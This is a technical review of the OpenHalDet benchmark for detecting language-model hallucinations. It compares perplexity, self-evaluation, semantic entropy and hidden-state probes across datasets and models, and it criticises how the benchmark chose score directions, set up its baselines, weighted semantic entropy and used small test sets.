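### One set of answers for every detector

Eight of the 17 datasets are for question answering, including TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, CoQA and two multiple-choice sets. The others cover summarization, mathematics, science problems, code, tool use, multilingual reading and answering from retrieved documents. The four main models are Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B.

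For each question, the model writes one answer to be graded and five samples at a temperature of 1.0. The samples use top-p 0.9, which leaves out the least likely tokens at each step. GPT-4o-mini labels each graded answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and Li and colleagues drop the abstentions. GPT-4o-mini labels the programs by comparing them with reference solutions, although running tests would have been more reliable.

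The researchers split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. A probe therefore always trains on the same kind of question it is tested on, which is the easiest case. TriviaQA has about 5,900 training answers, but the code dataset HumanEval has fewer than 100.

### Question answering

The scores are AUROCs averaged over the eight question sets. P(True) is the variant that Li and colleagues call self-evaluation. MIND and PRISM are probes like SAPLMA. MIND reads the final layer, and PRISM reads hidden states that the model produces when given a guiding prompt.

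| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| P(True) | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| MIND | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.783 |
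| PRISM | 0.820 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.710 |

A probe performs best on all four models. Perplexity is the best untrained score on both Llama models, but P(True) outperforms it on both Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy performs worse than perplexity on all four.

For Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA's average lead of 0.050 over perplexity varies widely across datasets. On TriviaQA, SAPLMA scores 0.917 and perplexity 0.910, and on the multiple-choice set CommonsenseQA, perplexity scores higher. TruthfulQA and SQuAD v2 account for about 70% of the average lead. SQuAD v2 includes questions that the supplied passage doesn't answer, and a probe may learn to recognise those. On TruthfulQA, it may learn which questions invite a popular misconception.

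Qwen3 8B's average includes unreliable scores from HotpotQA, where the test set seems to have been very small. All the HotpotQA scores for this model are multiples of 1/128, which is consistent with comparing 64 pairs of right and wrong answers and giving half credit for ties. For example, 4 wrong answers and 16 right ones would make 64 pairs, whereas the HotpotQA test for Llama 3.2 had 996 answers. P(True) scored 0.969 on this small set and perplexity scored 0.531. Without HotpotQA, P(True)'s average lead over perplexity for Qwen3 8B shrinks from 0.102 to 0.054.

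### Mathematics, code and tool use

In the next table, the first figure is for Llama 3.1 8B and the second for Qwen3 8B. In the tool-use test, the model must choose a tool from a list and write the call.

| | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.83 / 0.79 |
| P(True) | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.79 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 0.69 |
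| Semantic entropy | 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| EigenScore | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.61 |
| SAPLMA | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.60 | 0.93 / 0.90 |
| MIND | 0.84 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| PRISM | 0.81 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.52 | 0.87 / 0.81 |

Probes are strongest on tool use, where perplexity is also a good baseline for three of the four models. On code, they lose their lead to EigenScore for Llama 3.1 8B and to P(True) for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The small number of training programs may be one reason.

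In mathematics, P(True) beats every probe on Qwen3 8B. Several untrained scores also beat the probes on Qwen3 14B, but the average depends on very few wrong answers. Llama 3.2's SVAMP test had 140 problems, and nearly all of Qwen3 14B's AUROCs on SVAMP are consistent with a test of that size with 5 wrong answers and 135 right ones. P(True) scored 0.999 on SVAMP but only 0.640 on GSM8K, where perplexity scored highest at 0.737.

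### The 70-billion-parameter model

Li and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B on seven of the datasets, five with questions and two with code. These are the averages for that model and for Llama 3.1 8B on the same seven:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.739 | 0.718 |
| P(True) | 0.722 | 0.740 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.685 | 0.707 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.635 | 0.620 |
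| SAPLMA | 0.809 | 0.757 |
| MIND | 0.763 | 0.796 |
| PRISM | 0.796 | 0.791 |

Perplexity's lead over verbalized confidence falls from 0.054 to 0.011, and verbalized confidence scores higher on five of the seven datasets, including TruthfulQA (0.732 against 0.658). These results fit the earlier signs that verbalized confidence improves with stronger models. The best probe still leads perplexity by nearly 0.08.

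### Choosing the direction on the test set

No AUROC in these results is below 0.5, although several detectors are close to guessing on some datasets. The appendices explain why. For each detector and dataset, the researchers use the labels of the full test set to decide whether a high score means a wrong answer or a right one. If $A$ is the AUROC in the detector's normal direction, they report

$$\max(A,\; 1 - A)$$

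A detector with an AUROC of 0.42 therefore appears with 0.58, although it does worse than guessing when used in the normal direction. Users have no labelled test set to help them decide whether to reverse its scores.

The rule also raises the scores of useless detectors, most of all on small test sets. Llama 3.2's HumanEval test set has 33 programs, 10 with one label and 23 with the other. A random score's AUROC on this set has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so it averages about 0.59 after the direction is chosen. On TriviaQA, with nearly 2,000 test answers, a random score would average only about 0.51.

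This problem doesn't affect strong results such as perplexity's 0.910 on TriviaQA, which can hardly be a reversed score. It casts doubt on values below about 0.6, which are common for semantic entropy and verbalized confidence. Results on the small datasets are also uncertain. For Llama 3.2, perplexity's published 95% confidence interval runs from 0.81 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.30 to 0.77 on the smaller HumanEval.

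### How the simple scores were set up

Perplexity is the only single-answer likelihood score in OpenHalDet. The benchmark omits the sum of token log-probabilities, which beat the length-normalized version on short answers in several earlier tests. Adding it would not require generating new answers, because the software already stores the token probabilities. The benchmark also omits answer length as a score on its own.

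OpenHalDet tests verbalized confidence with a single prompt. In a separate call, it tells the model to act as "a strict evaluator" and reply with one number from 0.0 to 1.0. If the program finds no number in the reply, it records a confidence of 0.5. Models usually state values above 0.8, so this default can rank an answer among the least confident regardless of whether it is correct. Li and colleagues don't report how often the default was used. On GSM8K, verbalized confidence for Qwen3 8B has an AUROC of exactly 0.500, as it would if every answer had received the same value. Trying a few prompts on the validation split would have been a fairer test.

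Some other cells deserve little weight. For Qwen3 8B, perplexity and length-normalized entropy have identical AUROCs on 13 of the 17 datasets. They should differ, because perplexity is computed from the graded answer and length-normalized entropy from five samples. A fallback described in the appendix could cause the match. If the likelihoods of the samples are unavailable, the entropy program uses the average negative log-likelihood of the graded answer, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. But SAR needs the same sample likelihoods and has different AUROCs, so they must have been available when SAR ran. The paper doesn't mention the matching values.

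HaloScope, a detector based on hidden states, shows a similar repetition. Its AUROCs for the two Llama models match to a hundredth of a percentage point on nine datasets. Two models that wrote different answers would be very unlikely to produce these matches by chance.

### What the labels add

According to their detailed descriptions, the semantic entropy probe and MIND both learn from the correctness labels of the training split, although an overview table lists the first as trained on semantic entropy and the second as unsupervised. The benchmark therefore doesn't test Kossen and colleagues' idea of a probe that needs no graded answers. It also doesn't include a classifier trained on likelihood and length with the same labels.

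The cost measurements show how much the number of labels matters. To make them, Li and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 3B on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets, which leaves at most 60 for training. The first column below gives the average AUROCs from these small runs, and the second gives the averages from the main results on the same datasets.

| | Up to 100 examples | Full datasets |
|---|---|---|
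| Perplexity | 0.773 | 0.673 |
| SAPLMA | 0.583 | 0.725 |
| MIND | 0.629 | 0.725 |
| PRISM | 0.682 | 0.701 |

With a few dozen labels, all three probes perform much worse than perplexity. These tests had only about 20 answers each, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but the result suggests that someone with few graded answers should start with likelihood.

Another large re-run, *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), also favours probes. It tested 22 methods on 12 open models and six collections of text. A simple measure of text similarity reached near-perfect scores on widely used benchmarks, so the way those benchmarks were built must reveal the labels. Under controlled conditions, most established methods were close to guessing. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA and the researchers' own probe, DRIFT. The two studies' results differ for simple scores such as perplexity, which did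 much better than guessing on most of OpenHalDet's question sets.

### The conflict over semantic entropy

*The Illusion of Progress* also tested Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and semantic entropy beat perplexity there when the prompt had no examples. In OpenHalDet, perplexity wins by a wide margin. TriviaQA and SQuAD appear in both studies:

| | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
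| TriviaQA, *The Illusion of Progress*, no examples | 0.789 | 0.832 |
| TriviaQA, *The Illusion of Progress*, five examples | 0.826 | 0.849 |
| TriviaQA, OpenHalDet | 0.910 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD, *The Illusion of Progress*, no examples | 0.687 | 0.705 |
| SQuAD, *The Illusion of Progress*, five examples | 0.758 | 0.741 |
| SQuAD, OpenHalDet | 0.756 | 0.615 |

The studies differ in several ways, and most of these differences could be tested:

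| | *The Illusion of Progress* | OpenHalDet | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Ten | Five, with top-p 0.9 | Recompute with five of the ten |
| Prompt | Asks for the briefest answer | General template has no such request | Run both prompts on the same questions |
| Refusals | Count as wrong | Left out | Score the same answers both ways |
| SQuAD | Question only | Passage supplied, some questions unanswerable | Run both versions |
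| Weight of each sample | Cites the *Nature* method | Raw likelihood of the whole sample | Recompute from the stored samples |
| Entailment model | Not named | RoBERTa-large | Substitute DeBERTa-large |

Refusals can't explain the TriviaQA result, because Llama refused only 39 of 3,842 questions when prompted without examples. The number of samples is also an unlikely cause, since semantic entropy worked well with five samples in tests by Ciosek and colleagues. SelfCheckGPT, which uses the same five samples and the same entailment model, has an AUROC of 0.920 on TriviaQA for Llama. The samples therefore clearly contain useful information, although SelfCheckGPT has the advantage of comparing them with the graded answer.

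The weights are a more likely cause. The standard method uses length-normalized likelihoods, whereas Li and colleagues compute the weights directly from the raw log-likelihoods of the five samples. Suppose five samples give five different answers, with log-likelihoods of −10, −14, −15, −16 and −17. The first receives 97% of the weight, and the semantic entropy is 0.15. Equal weights would give 1.61, the maximum. The more the log-likelihoods differ, as they easily do in long answers, the more one sample dominates and hides the disagreement. This fits the results in mathematics, where semantic entropy scored 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.81.

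Grouping answers by meaning may cause further errors in semantic entropy. The description of the method doesn't mention adding the question to the answers before testing for entailment, which the original method does. It also doesn't mention replacing option letters with the option text for multiple-choice questions, as SelfCheckGPT does, so the entailment model may have had to decide whether "A" entails "B".

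One result doesn't fit this explanation. For Llama 3.2 3B, the same program gives semantic entropy 0.791 on TriviaQA, not far below perplexity at 0.831. The problem therefore affected the larger model much more, perhaps because its answers were longer or its stored likelihoods are faulty. Recomputing semantic entropy from counts of the stored samples would show whether the weights are the cause, without generating new text. Until then, the benchmark is weak evidence against semantic entropy, though it is useful evidence about perplexity.

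### Costs

OpenHalDet also measured the time each detector needed for up to 100 examples on one GPU, averaged over the four datasets. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds, SAPLMA 4.6 and verbalized confidence 10.9. P(True) took 173.9 seconds because in this version the model writes an evaluation of about 68 tokens before its verdict. Reading the probability of a single token would be much faster. Most methods that use five samples took between 434 and 453 seconds.

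SAR is listed at 5.1 seconds, although it needs the same five samples. The figure presumably leaves out the time to generate them.

Semantic entropy took about 99 times as long as perplexity, but this ratio exaggerates the difference for a user because the times don't include generating the original answers. If five samples take about 430 seconds, one set of answers takes about 86. Answering and scoring would then take roughly 90 seconds with perplexity and 530 with semantic entropy, about six times as long.

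### Cut-offs on unfamiliar questions

OpenHalDet measures how well methods rank answers, but a working system also needs a cut-off for flagging them. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the cut-off is set on a different kind of question from those the system receives. It tests 19 methods on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, using five samples per question, grouping the samples with DeBERTa and excluding refusals.

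For each share of wrong answers that a user might want to catch, they set a cut-off on 500 graded answers and measured the share it caught among 1,000 test answers. The average gap between the two is the average recall error. If a user wants to catch 80% of the wrong answers and the cut-off catches 70%, the error for that target is 0.10. These are the errors for Llama on TriviaQA, with cut-offs from three sources:

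| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |

Semantic entropy's cut-offs transfer slightly better than likelihood's here, but the two are about equal for GPT-4o-mini. Verbalized confidence has a large error even with a cut-off from TriviaQA itself, probably because of tied scores.

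A prompt can also make the ranking worse. When Bakman and colleagues told the models to answer with confidence and avoid any hesitation, most methods did worse. For GPT-4o-mini, performance fell most for scores based on token probabilities and less for scores based on agreement among samples. Typing errors and earlier turns of conversation did little harm.

Their results also include a rare test of what labels can add to token probabilities. One of the 19 methods, LARS, is a small transformer trained on 18,000 graded answers. Its inputs are the question, the answer's tokens and their probabilities. It uses no hidden states, so it also works with GPT-4o-mini. For that model, the best method without labels had a PRR of 0.74 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on GSM8K, while LARS reached 0.77 and 0.69. Because LARS uses the text as well as the probabilities, some of this gain may come from recognising hard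 questions. Its cut-offs also transferred badly between datasets. For GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, the recall error was 0.048 with a cut-off from TriviaQA and 0.289 with one from GSM8K.
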